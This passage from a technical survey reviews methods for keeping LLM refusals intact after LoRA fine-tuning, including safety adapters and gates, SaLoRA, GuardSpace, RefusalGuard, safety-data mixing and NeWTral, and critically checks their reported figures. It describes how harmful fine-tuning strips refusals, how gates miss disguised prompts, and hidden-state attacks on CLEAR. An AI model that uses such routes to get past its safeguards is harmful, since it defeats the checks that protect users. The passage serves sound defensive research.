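CLEAR's adapter alters the model's hidden states. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a method that runs small safety modules beside a frozen model. These modules read the model's hidden states but don't change them. Most are separate small networks, so "adapter" has a broader meaning here than in LoRA.

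One module classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. Another proposes its own scores, called logits, for each possible next word. The system blends these with the model's logits:

next-word probabilities = softmax(λ × model's logits + (1 − λ) × safety module's logits)

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The model scores them 2 and 0, and the safety module scores them −1 and 3. At λ = 1, only the model's scores count, and "Sorry" has a probability of 12%. Its probability rises to 73% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0. An operator can therefore change the strength of the safety behaviour by adjusting λ, without retraining.

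The classifier can also set λ for each prompt. In the published tests, it left λ at 1 for prompts it classified as safe and lowered it to 0 for those it classified as unsafe. The classifier is a narrow copy of the base model that takes hidden states from every layer as input. On prompts from the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.93 or 0.94 for four base models, about as good as separate full-size guard models, which scored 0.90 to 0.94. It added less than 1% to the computation, while a separate full-size guard model doubles it.

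Krishna and colleagues tested the switch on Zephyr-7B, a model that follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training. StrongREJECT scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and a low score means little harmful help. JailbreakBench results are reported here as safety scores, so higher is better.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
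| original | 0.58 | 15 | 7.07 | 51.20 |
| safety-tuned with LoRA, always on | 0.04 | 66 | 6.37 | 45.99 |
| small side network, switched | 0.04 | 74 | 6.89 | 48.69 |
| copy of the last two layers, switched | 0.11 | 55 | 7.07 | 50.15 |

The small side network gives the paper's headline result, a 93% lower StrongREJECT score with 98% of MT-Bench performance kept. However, StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless replies, and this network wrote much worse text as λ approached 0, the setting used in the table. Some of the 93% may therefore come from poor replies rather than clear refusals. The copied layers start out writing exactly as the base model does, so their smaller improvement of 81% is probably easier to trust.

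The MMLU column gives a lower limit on the classifier's false alarms. A prompt that the classifier judges safe gets the original model's answer, so every lost point must come from a question the classifier flagged. The score fell by 2.5 points with the side network, so the classifier flagged at least 2.5% of the exam questions.

Zephyr rarely refused requests to begin with, so these results concern adding safety to a model that lacks it. They don't show how well the modules work when a task adapter has weakened a model's refusals.

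### HyperSafe: a new gate for each tuned model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRA-tuned models. *DataShield* found that harmful and harmless prompts remain clearly separable inside a model after benign fine-tuning, which gives some reason to expect a gate to work on LoRA-tuned models.

HyperSafe attaches a side network that takes the tuned model's hidden states for the prompt and computes a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise the tuned model answers with its weights unchanged. HyperSafe has no safety adapter to strengthen or weaken, so it is closer to a filter. The side network has 12 layers, each a quarter as wide as the model's, and adds 3–4% to the parameter count.

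A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. The repairer runs 50 prompts from the task through the tuned model and averages the hidden states at each layer. The hypernetwork turns those averages into a side network in less than a minute. The repairer doesn't need any safety examples and doesn't have to train anything.

Each base model needs its own hypernetwork, which must be trained first, and this is much more work. Aliev and colleagues tuned models on 22 datasets with LoRA, trained a side network for each, and then trained the hypernetwork to reproduce those side networks. They did this in three rounds, each time leaving four datasets out of the hypernetwork's training, and tested it on the 12 models tuned on the omitted datasets. The table gives average rates of harmful answers on three prompt sets.

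| Model | Harmful prompts | Untuned | LoRA | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

Aliev and colleagues report that the rate rose from 1–5% to 19–31% after tuning and fell below 1% after recovery. The highest rate for any single tuned model after recovery was 0.7%. Average task accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen. Fine-tuning the model on a single safety example also made Llama safe, but lowered its average accuracy to 54.0%.

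Llama's losses on two tasks were larger than the average. Its accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, and its score on Dolly, the set of general instructions, fell from 37.8% to 34.4%. Since the side network has no effect on accepted prompts, the system must have refused at least 3.5% of the news articles. Reports of wars and crimes may have triggered the refusals, though the paper doesn't identify a cause.

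BeaverTails supplied both the harmful prompts for training the side networks and 700 of the test prompts. The two sets don't overlap, but they share a source and probably a style. AdvBench and HEx-PHI weren't used in training, so the near-zero rates on them are better evidence.

Another problem is that the harmless prompts in both training and testing all came from the tuned model's own task. If that task is answering multiple-choice science questions, a side network could do well by refusing everything else. The Alpaca result counts against this, because Alpaca's instructions are varied and Llama's score there barely moved, from 39.0% to 38.9%. But Aliev and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so nobody knows how often HyperSafe would refuse them.

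They also compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier. They report a "harmful rate" of 6.5% on AdvBench, 6.7% on HEx-PHI and 53.6% on BeaverTails for Llama Guard, against 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1% for HyperSafe. The Llama Guard figures can hardly be rates of harmful answers, because even the worst of the 12 Llama models gave harmful answers to only 41.7% of the BeaverTails prompts with no guard, and adding a filter can't raise that to 53.6%. The figures are probably the share of prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag. A model may still refuse a prompt that its guard has missed, so the comparison favours HyperSafe. BeaverTails also favours HyperSafe because of the shared source. A fair test would put both guards in front of the same tuned models and also count false alarms.

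It is also unclear how much tailoring the side network to each model helps. When the researchers replaced the task's calibration prompts with general ones, average accuracy on four Llama tasks fell from 61.6% to 60.1% and the harmful rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.3%. A side network made for a LoRA-tuned model also worked unchanged on a fully fine-tuned one. One side network per base model might work nearly as well, but the paper doesn't report results for that simpler option.

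### When the gate is wrong

All three methods depend on the gate. If the gate gives a harmful prompt a low score, the safety module has little or no effect, however effective it is when active. The user then gets the underlying model's response. An instruct model may still refuse, but a model whose task adapter has damaged its safety is more likely to comply.

Suppose a gate misses 10% of harmful prompts and the tuned model, on its own, answers 30% of harmful prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, the system would answer 3% of harmful prompts overall. That assumption is doubtful when the gate reads the model's own hidden states, because a disguised request that gets past the gate may well get past the model too. In the worst case, the model would answer every harmful prompt the gate misses, and the rate would be 10%.

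False alarms will probably far outnumber misses, because most requests are harmless. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a gate that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 509 requests, of which about 500 are harmless. How a method handles flagged requests therefore matters a great deal. CLEAR applies the adapter in proportion to the score, so a doubtful prompt may still get a useful answer. HyperSafe refuses flagged requests outright. Apple's switch has the safety module generate the reply, so the effect of a false alarm depends on the quality of that module's replies.

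A gate's accuracy also varies with the prompts. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and measured F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. F1 was 99% on WildJailbreak, but 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. CLEAR's gate trains on WildJailbreak, so good separation there may not predict how well it handles other requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing classifiers of this kind performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled the change better, and combining them with a language model prompted to judge the request gave the best accuracy with little compute.

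CLEAR and HyperSafe also score the prompt only once, before the reply begins, so neither can react if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, checks the model's current state before each new word. If that state looks risky, a binary gate switches on a LoRA adapter for the next several words. While the gate is off, each word comes from exactly the original model. Repeated checks give the system more chances to catch a risk it missed earlier, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

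### Speed and deliberate attacks

Unlike a merged adapter, a gated one needs extra computation for every request. Of the three teams, only Krishna and colleagues report measured times. For a batch of 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each, their classifier increased the time for one pass through the model by about 5%, from 1.96 to 2.07 seconds. The copied layers added about 7% to the time for a pass through Zephyr. The team timed each module separately, so the exact delay from using both is unknown.

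*CLEAR* gives training times but no response times. Its gate has only 664,129 parameters in the smaller model, but the model has to read each prompt twice. The second reading should matter most for long documents with short answers. HyperSafe's side network works only on the prompt, so a harmless reply should appear at the usual speed once it starts. Aliev and colleagues argue that HyperSafe therefore needs less computation than Llama Guard 4, but they didn't time either system.

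None of the three papers tests an attacker who knows about the gate and rewrites prompts to lower its score. The closest test is an exploratory experiment on CLEAR, in which the researchers made small changes directly to Gemma's hidden states at three depths. Attacks succeeded 0% to 18.4% of the time against CLEAR, compared with 31% to 54% against the always-on adapter. But CLEAR was combined with another defence that pulled the hidden states back towards those of harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show what the gate achieves alone. The attack was also designed to make the model comply, not to fool the gate. The Gemini researchers tested classifiers for cyber misuse against adaptive attacks, and their findings informed the ones that Google now runs in Gemini, but those classifiers detect misuse and don't control a safety adapter.

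## SaLoRA and safety data: protecting refusals during training

A gate is meant to keep harmful requests away from a damaged task adapter without changing the adapter. Someone who trains the adapter can instead try to prevent the damage by restricting what the adapter can change or adding refusals to the training data. Neither option helps a user who has downloaded a finished adapter.

### SaLoRA: blocking some output directions

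In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) first measured how much LoRA changes a model's internal response to harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden features of Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful prompts and their refusals from harmless exchanges. On LoRA-tuned copies of the model, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer. This means the features had moved, but a new classifier trained on the tuned model might still have separated the two groups, so the model had not necessarily lost its ability to recognise harm.

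SaLoRA tries to keep these features in place. Before training, the developer runs harmful prompts paired with refusals through the model and finds the strongest output directions of each weight matrix W, much as in LSSF. The developer keeps the top 32 as the columns of a matrix U and computes

C = I − UUᵀ

UUᵀ picks out the part of an output that lies along the 32 directions, so C removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged. The adapter contributes CBA instead of BA. C stays fixed while B and A train.

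Suppose a layer's output has two numbers, and harmful prompts mostly produce outputs along the first. U is then (1, 0), and C sets the first number of the adapter's contribution to zero. If the task pushes the adapter to add (−0.6, 0.5), C changes this to (0, 0.5).

SaLoRA takes its directions from the model's outputs on harmful prompts and treats any movement along them as dangerous, whereas Safe LoRA treats movement along its alignment directions as safe. SaLoRA can therefore block an update that reverses refusal, which Safe LoRA's test misses, but it also blocks one that would strengthen refusal.

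### Starting values and original results

C removes part of the training signal, which makes the adapter harder to train. To compensate, Li and colleagues start the adapter from weights that the task already uses. They find the strongest output directions for a sample of the task data, U_t, and the r strongest components of W itself, ŪS̄V̄ᵀ. The starting values are

B₀ = U_tU_tᵀŪ√S̄ and A₀ = √S̄V̄ᵀ

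The method subtracts CB₀A₀ from W so that the model begins as an exact copy of the original. After training, the layer's weights are

W + C(BA − B₀A₀)

The total change is the sum of two low-rank products, so it fits in an ordinary LoRA adapter of twice the rank. The adapter file is twice as large, but the model doesn't need C at run time. The starting values matter a great deal. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA was less accurate than plain LoRA on reasoning tasks.

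In the main safety test, the researchers trained four models on the harmless Alpaca instructions. They used 70% of AdvBench's harmful prompts to build C and tested on the other 30%, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows the share of harmful answers with rank-32 adapters.

| Model | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 31.7% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 3.5% |
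| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 71.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% |

SaLoRA was the safest method on every model, but the prompts used to build C came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the results may not carry over fully to other kinds of request. Mistral also became safer than it was before fine-tuning, which is odd because SaLoRA only preserves refusals. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features and left the safety features relatively stronger.

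The SaLoRA paper measures utility by training Llama-2-7B on 15,000 commonsense questions and testing it on eight tasks. At rank 32, SaLoRA raised average accuracy from LoRA's 60.5% to 62.3% and cut harmful answers from 5.8% to 1.4%. The whole accuracy gain comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings. LoRA scored 31.1% on it, not far above guessing, and SaLoRA scored 47.6%. Without HellaSwag, LoRA averages 64.7% and SaLoRA 64.4%. At ranks 16 and 64, SaLoRA stays ahead even without HellaSwag, so it seems to sacrifice little accuracy, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weaker.

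The extra computation is small. Preparation took about seven minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the training run took 2.98 hours instead of 2.95.

### Later tests of SaLoRA

The 2026 lifecycle survey by Li and colleagues, a different team, tested SaLoRA on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They first trained each model on 5,000 Alpaca examples and counted refusal phrases in its replies to 100 harmful requests. The untuned Llama refused 82% of the requests, compared with 95% after plain LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 100% to 99% with either method.

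Plain LoRA did no real damage here, so SaLoRA had almost nothing to prevent, although the survey presents this result as support for SaLoRA. On Llama, the two methods differ by four requests. In another of the survey's experiments, the same untuned Llama refused 74% of 50 requests, so a difference of a few points could easily come from the choice of prompts.

In the survey's other test, 250 harmful questions with compliant answers replaced 5% of the training examples. With plain LoRA, the attack success rate was 96% on Llama and 94% on Qwen. SaLoRA lowered it only slightly, to 84% and 88%. A developer who can't rule out harmful examples in the training data therefore shouldn't rely on SaLoRA alone.

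Other teams report mixed results for SaLoRA. In the SafeGene experiments, it was slightly safer than both SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA. But Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, report that their reproduction of SaLoRA did consistently worse than every other method they tested. They left it out of their tables, so readers can't tell how much worse it was or whether their settings caused the poor result.

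### Why blocking some directions isn't enough

Harmful training examples directly reward compliance, and SaLoRA blocks few of the changes the adapter can make. An attention matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 output dimensions, and C blocks 32 of them, less than 1%, which leaves 4,064 that training can use.

For example, suppose a layer outputs (1.0, 0.2) on a harmful prompt, and a later layer triggers a refusal if the first number is larger than the second. SaLoRA stops the adapter from changing the first number, but training on harmful answers can still raise the second by 1.0. The output is then (1.0, 1.2), and the model complies.

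In a real network, a layer's output can still change along the blocked directions in U. C restricts only what the adapter adds to that layer. Adapters in earlier layers can change the layer's input, which changes the output of the original matrix W, including along those directions.

The choice of directions may also be part of the problem. U contains the strongest output directions on harmful prompts, but the calculation doesn't compare them with outputs on harmless prompts. Some of the 32 directions may therefore carry grammar or subject matter common to all text, while weaker directions that matter for refusal may be left unprotected.

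When the training data is harmless, bypassing SaLoRA's block does little to reduce the training loss. This probably explains why SaLoRA is much better at preventing accidental damage than at resisting harmful examples.

### GuardSpace: blocking the inputs

GuardSpace, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, restricts the inputs to which an adapter can respond. The developer collects a layer's inputs on harmful prompts in a matrix X and computes K = XXᵀ. An eigenvalue of K measures how strongly those inputs use a particular direction. The developer gathers the directions with an eigenvalue of zero into a matrix Q and inserts a fixed projector into the adapter:

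P = QQᵀ
adapter's contribution = BAPx

For any input x in X, Px is zero, so the adapter contributes nothing, whatever the values of B and A. If every adapted layer satisfies this condition exactly, the network processes those prompts as it did before.

This also explains why GuardSpace can resist harmful training data. When Px is zero, changing B or A does not affect the output, so the training signal for both is zero. SaLoRA removes only a few output directions from the training signal, so the adapter still learns from the rest.

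The protection is less complete for new prompts. Suppose the sampled harmful inputs all lie along (1, 0), so P keeps only the second number. A new harmful request might produce the input (0.9, 0.4), which P changes to (0, 0.4), so the adapter can still change the response. In tests on Llama-2, a projector built from 120 prompts left a harmful score of 24.8%, while using more than 220 prompts lowered it to about 4–6%.

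The implementation can't follow the formula exactly. If the 520 prompts average 20 words or word pieces each, they give 10,400 input vectors, which would normally use all 4,096 input directions to some extent. No eigenvalue would then be exactly zero, so P would be zero and the adapter couldn't learn anything. The implementation presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate even for the sampled prompts.

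GuardSpace also chooses the adapter's starting values. It multiplies W by K, takes the 128 weakest components of the product and multiplies them by K⁻¹ to convert them back to weights. These components of W have little effect on harmful prompts, so changing them should do less damage. But on Llama-2, removing this step raised the harmful score only from 3.6% to 5.2%, while removing the projector raised it to 52.0%.

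Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful answers. AsFT penalises the part of an update that lies outside the alignment direction during training. "Mixed data" means plain LoRA with a few safety examples added.

| Model and task | Untuned | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Mixed data | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
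| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 28.9 / 2.4 | 94.5 / 48.0 | 89.2 / 11.2 | 93.4 / 9.2 | 93.3 / 6.0 | 95.6 / 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 64.7 / 2.4 | 84.3 / 17.6 | 81.2 / 5.6 | 84.3 / 16.8 | 84.3 / 4.0 | 85.6 / 2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, arithmetic | 13.8 / 2.4 | 23.8 / 56.0 | 23.6 / 36.0 | 19.3 / 17.6 | 26.0 / 14.4 | 28.0 / 3.6 |
| Qwen-2-7B, arithmetic | 49.0 / 4.8 | 66.4 / 30.0 | 50.4 / 10.4 | 63.0 / 7.2 | 63.4 / 7.2 | 65.4 / 3.2 |
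| Gemma-2-9B, arithmetic | 77.2 / 2.0 | 69.8 / 50.0 | 77.0 / 6.0 | 76.2 / 2.8 | 74.2 / 4.8 | 70.2 / 2.8 |

GuardSpace had the lowest harmful score in every row, though it tied on Gemma. When 20% of Llama-2's arithmetic data was harmful, GuardSpace scored 2.4%, compared with 60.0% for LoRA. With no harmful data, AsFT was slightly safer, at 2.4% against GuardSpace's 2.8%.

The accuracy comparison favours GuardSpace, because its adapters had rank 128 while the other LoRA-based methods used rank 8, giving it 16 times as many trainable parameters per adapted matrix. Even so, its accuracy on Gemma was seven points lower than the untuned model's. Anyone reproducing the results should also check which prompts were used for the projector. The paper calls them RealToxicityPrompts, but its reference and download link both point to SORRY-Bench, a different collection.

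### RefusalGuard: a price on changing refusals

Asif and Amiri try to protect the directions that govern refusal. Their method, RefusalGuard, uses representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead of a LoRA adapter. ReFT freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its hidden states at chosen layers and positions in the text, so an operator can't merge the result into the weights as with LoRA.

Before training, the developer finds a few refusal directions in the instruct model and builds a projector P onto them. If an edit changes a hidden state by δ, training minimises

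task loss + λ‖Pδ‖²

With a refusal direction of (1, 0), an edit of (0.3, 0.4) adds 0.09λ to the loss, while an edit of (0, 0.5), which has the same length, adds nothing. The penalty discourages changes to refusal, and λ sets how strongly, whereas a fixed projector would forbid them.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ranges cover three sets of harmful prompts. Accuracy is measured on the training task, except in the last row, where it is measured on arithmetic.

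| Training data | LoRA attack success rate | RefusalGuard attack success rate | LoRA accuracy | RefusalGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions (OpenOrca) | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Ten harmful examples | 69–75% | 0.9–2.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

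With harmless data, RefusalGuard removed most of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about two points. With harmful data, it scored nine points lower than LoRA on arithmetic and between six and seven points lower on two other tests.

A separate experiment varied λ. At λ = 0, which is ordinary ReFT, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41% during training, so editing hidden states doesn't protect refusals by itself. At λ = 0.1, the attack success rate reached only 12%, and utility was 77.2% instead of 78.1%. At λ = 0.5, the attack success rate stayed at 7%, but utility fell to 74.9%. A moderate penalty therefore seems to give most of the protection with little loss of utility.

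These figures need independent confirmation because the paper's measurements are inconsistent here too. After training on ten harmful examples, the protected Llama refused 98% of the requests in DirectHarm, yet 33% of its responses received a top or near-top harmfulness rating. On arithmetic, the exact-match score is higher than plain accuracy, although the paper describes exact match as the stricter measure. The researchers didn't compare RefusalGuard with SaLoRA or mixed data. SaLoRA failed after training on 250 harmful examples, a much larger test than RefusalGuard's ten, so the results don't show which method resists harmful training better.

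### Mixing safety examples into the task data

The simplest prevention leaves LoRA unchanged and adds harmful prompts, paired with good refusals, to the task data. The training objective then becomes

Σ over task examples of −log p(answer) + Σ over safety examples of −log p(refusal)

A change that makes those refusals less likely now raises the loss. Unlike SaLoRA, this method doesn't select directions in advance, so training can counteract damage to refusals anywhere in the adapter. The developer needs the task data, a set of safety examples and control of the training, but no second model or special code.

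The "mixed data" column in the GuardSpace table shows that adding even a few safety examples to the training data can work well. Zhang and colleagues set the number of safety examples to 10% of the number of harmful ones. With 100 harmful examples, that is about ten safety examples, or 1% of the training data. At a batch size of eight, at most one batch in 13 would contain a safety example. Harmful answers still fell from 30.0% to 7.2% on Qwen-2 and from 50.0% to 2.8% on Gemma. On Gemma, mixing in safety data matched GuardSpace's harmfulness score, and its accuracy was six points higher.

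Results on Llama-2 were less consistent. Mixing in safety data reduced harmful answers from 48.0% to 9.2% when the model was trained on film reviews, but only from 17.6% to 16.8% when it was trained on news topics. On arithmetic, mixing also lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

The comparison puts data mixing at a disadvantage, because GuardSpace used 520 prompts to build its projector. It also gives little evidence about the best proportion of safety examples. When the harmful share of the arithmetic data rose from 5% to 20%, the number of safety examples would have risen from about 5 to 20, yet the harmful score still rose from 13.2% to 43.6%. One safety example for every ten harmful ones is evidently too few there, but the researchers didn't try other ratios. By their formula, the run with no harmful data should have contained no safety examples and matched plain LoRA, but it scored 5.2% on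 harm and 20.5% on accuracy, compared with 8.8% and 24.6% for plain LoRA. Either they used a different rule for that run, or results vary by several points between runs.

Data mixing deserves a fuller test, especially since it beat every post-hoc repair in a comparison discussed below with NeWTral. The test would vary the number of safety examples, keep the task data fixed, and measure over-refusal at each step. None of the experiments on SaLoRA, GuardSpace or RefusalGuard measured over-refusal, so their low harmful scores could partly reflect refusals of harmless requests. Mixing in safety data also risks over-refusal, which *Self-Mined Hardness* found after training on adversarial safety examples. A developer can include harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse on wording alone.

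## NeWTral: a different correction for each adapter

Someone who has downloaded a finished adapter can't mix safety examples into its training data. Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA can still repair it, but each identifies the directions in the weights that matter for safety once, then uses them for every adapter on a given model. SaLoRA and LSSF (Zhou and colleagues) also rely on such a safety subspace. If the right correction differs between adapters, these methods will repair some and fail on others. NeWTral, short for Neural Weight Translation, uses trained networks to compute a new correction for each adapter.

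### Does safety have its own directions?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the pre-trained weights from the instruct weights, as Safe LoRA does, and treated the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the instruct models on mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should capture much more of the harmful training than of the mathematics training.

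The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the available directions. Accuracy is the GSM8K score after mathematics training. The harmfulness score, from 1 to 5, is for the model trained on harmful answers.

| Model | Part of the weight change kept | Arithmetic accuracy | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | none | 47% | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | random directions | 50% | 1.65 |
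| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | alignment directions | 53% | 1.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | all | 61% | 2.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | none | 20% | 1.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | random directions | 23% | 1.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | alignment directions | 24% | 2.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | all | 30% | 3.41 |

The alignment directions and the random ones accounted for about the same share of each change's squared size. The part along the alignment directions had more effect, but it raised both accuracy and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is more sensitive to changes along these directions, regardless of what the training teaches.

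The two effects differed in strength, though. On Llama-2, the alignment directions kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For accuracy, the figures were 40% and 30%. So these directions may have a special connection with safety in that model, but not one that helps Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA keeps the part of an adapter along the alignment directions, and here that part carried extra harm.

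In a second experiment, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but accuracy fell too. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much and cost less accuracy. (The published tables for this experiment carry the caption of the first one, which makes the size of the effect hard to check.)

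A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else in the weights, so the third experiment compared the weight changes directly:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The k₁ columns of Q₁ are the main directions of one weight change, and the k₂ columns of Q₂ are those of another. Within each matrix, the columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely inside the space spanned by the larger. For example, in three dimensions, a set containing the x and y directions and another containing y and z have an overlap of 0.5.

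Alignment training and harmful training have opposite effects on refusals. If safety had its own directions, the changes from these two kinds of training should overlap the most, because the measure ignores sign. They did not in any layer of the five models, and harmful training overlapped more with mathematics training than with alignment training. However, the harmful and mathematics runs started from the same instruct model and used the same settings, which could make them overlap regardless of what the model learned.

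Ponkshe and colleagues also repeated the experiments with models they had trained only on safe answers, which should give a cleaner safety direction. But this training barely worked. The Llama-2 version scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the pre-trained model and 1.74 for the instruct model, so the results are weak evidence about the directions that successful safety training produces. The main experiments also updated all the weights instead of training LoRA adapters, and tested only linear subspaces.

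In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether published methods for locating safety-critical weights choose the same weights when the harmful prompts change. They measured overlap across ten prompt sets by dividing the number of weights (or groups of weights) chosen every time by the number chosen at least once. Methods that examine the original model scored between 28% and 72%. When they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions, the scores fell to between 14% and 37%. A method that examines LoRA weights scored 39% on Llama-3-8B but only 1% on Mistral-7B.

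They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. But a ten-way comparison is strict, because even a weight that appears in nine of the ten sets lowers the score. For the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, one method scored 29%, while ten random selections of that size would share almost no weights. This suggests that some weights are selected consistently while others vary between sets.

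### Why other studies find a shared direction

*Safety at One Shot* (2026), by contrast, reports that gradients from different refusal examples fall in almost the same few directions, so one general example can replace a whole batch. A gradient is the direction of weight change that would most quickly make a given answer more likely. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also found safety gradients concentrated in a few directions, while those for mathematics and code were more spread out. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the safety and task gradients sometimes partly opposed each other.

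The low rank of a finished safety adapter is weaker evidence. When Mou and colleagues trained safety adapters with ranks from 4 to 20, each adapter used as many directions as its rank allowed, so the size of its "safety subspace" was set by the rank they had chosen.

The gradient results conflict less with the other findings than they seem to. A gradient describes the best small step for one model at one moment. That step may be the same for all refusal examples, but it can change as the model learns a task. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* itself argues that a developer needs to estimate the safety direction at each training step. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in one model, but doubt that those directions are specific to safety and stay fixed during further training, as a single correction for all adapters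 would require.

### Comparing corrections between domains

Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, measured how much the right correction varies. They trained pairs of LoRA adapters in eight domains, including medicine, law and chemistry. One adapter in each pair learned from domain data alone, and the other learned from the same data plus safety examples. The correction is the difference between their updates:

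correction = safe adapter's BA − unsafe adapter's BA

The NeWTral paper compared the corrections for 196 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-7B across all 28 pairs of domains. The mean cosine similarity was 0.028, and no comparison exceeded 0.30. The updates of an unsafe adapter and its own safe counterpart had a mean cosine similarity of 0.207. The paper concludes that no single direction can repair every adapter.

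Different corrections can restore the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when two weights add up to at least 1, and both weights start at 0. If a medical adapter's task depends on the first weight staying at 0, its correction is (0, 1), while a legal adapter whose task depends on the second weight staying at 0 gets (1, 0). Both corrections restore refusals, although the cosine between them is 0. A fixed correction of (0.5, 0.5) would also restore refusals, but it would disturb both tasks.

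This result is compatible with Mou and colleagues' finding that a safety update avoids the original model's main directions. They compared a safety update with the model it modifies, whereas the figure of 0.028 comes from comparing one domain's correction with another's. If the model's main direction is (1, 0, 0), corrections of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular both to it and to each other.

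However, 0.028 probably understates how much the useful parts of the corrections have in common. Two separately trained adapters differ for many reasons, including random variation, and subtracting one from the other keeps all those differences. If a shared safety component made up 2.8% of each correction's squared size and the rest was unrelated, the mean cosine would be 0.028. Training the same adapter twice with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is noise, but the paper doesn't report this control. It does report that safety data made adapters for different domains slightly more alike, raising their mean cosine from 0.034 to 0.085.

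### Two translators and a router

NeWTral learns from the paired adapters how to make an unsafe adapter safer. For each of seven pre-trained models, Arazzi and colleagues made about ten pairs of rank-32 adapters per domain. They trained NeWTral on eight pairs per domain and held out two for testing.

A "translator" is a neural network that takes one of an adapter's small matrices, A or B, as a list of numbers and returns a corrected list. For example, a 32 × 4096 matrix becomes a list of 131,072 numbers. One translator handles all matrices of the same shape, regardless of layer, so each adapter provides many training examples.

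NeWTral uses two kinds of translator. The conservative one makes small changes and uses a technique called flow matching. In training, it receives points on the straight line between an unsafe matrix and its safe counterpart:

x(t) = (1 − t) × unsafe matrix + t × safe matrix

It learns to predict a direction, which is the safe matrix minus the unsafe one. To repair a new adapter, it starts from the unsafe matrix and takes small steps in the predicted direction. The aggressive translator is a simpler network, trained to minimise squared error, that predicts the safe matrix in a single step.

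A third network, the router, decides how to blend the two results. It receives six basic facts about each matrix, such as the average and largest sizes of its numbers and the depth of its layer, and returns a gate g between 0 and 1:

repaired matrix = (1 − g) × conservative result + g × aggressive result

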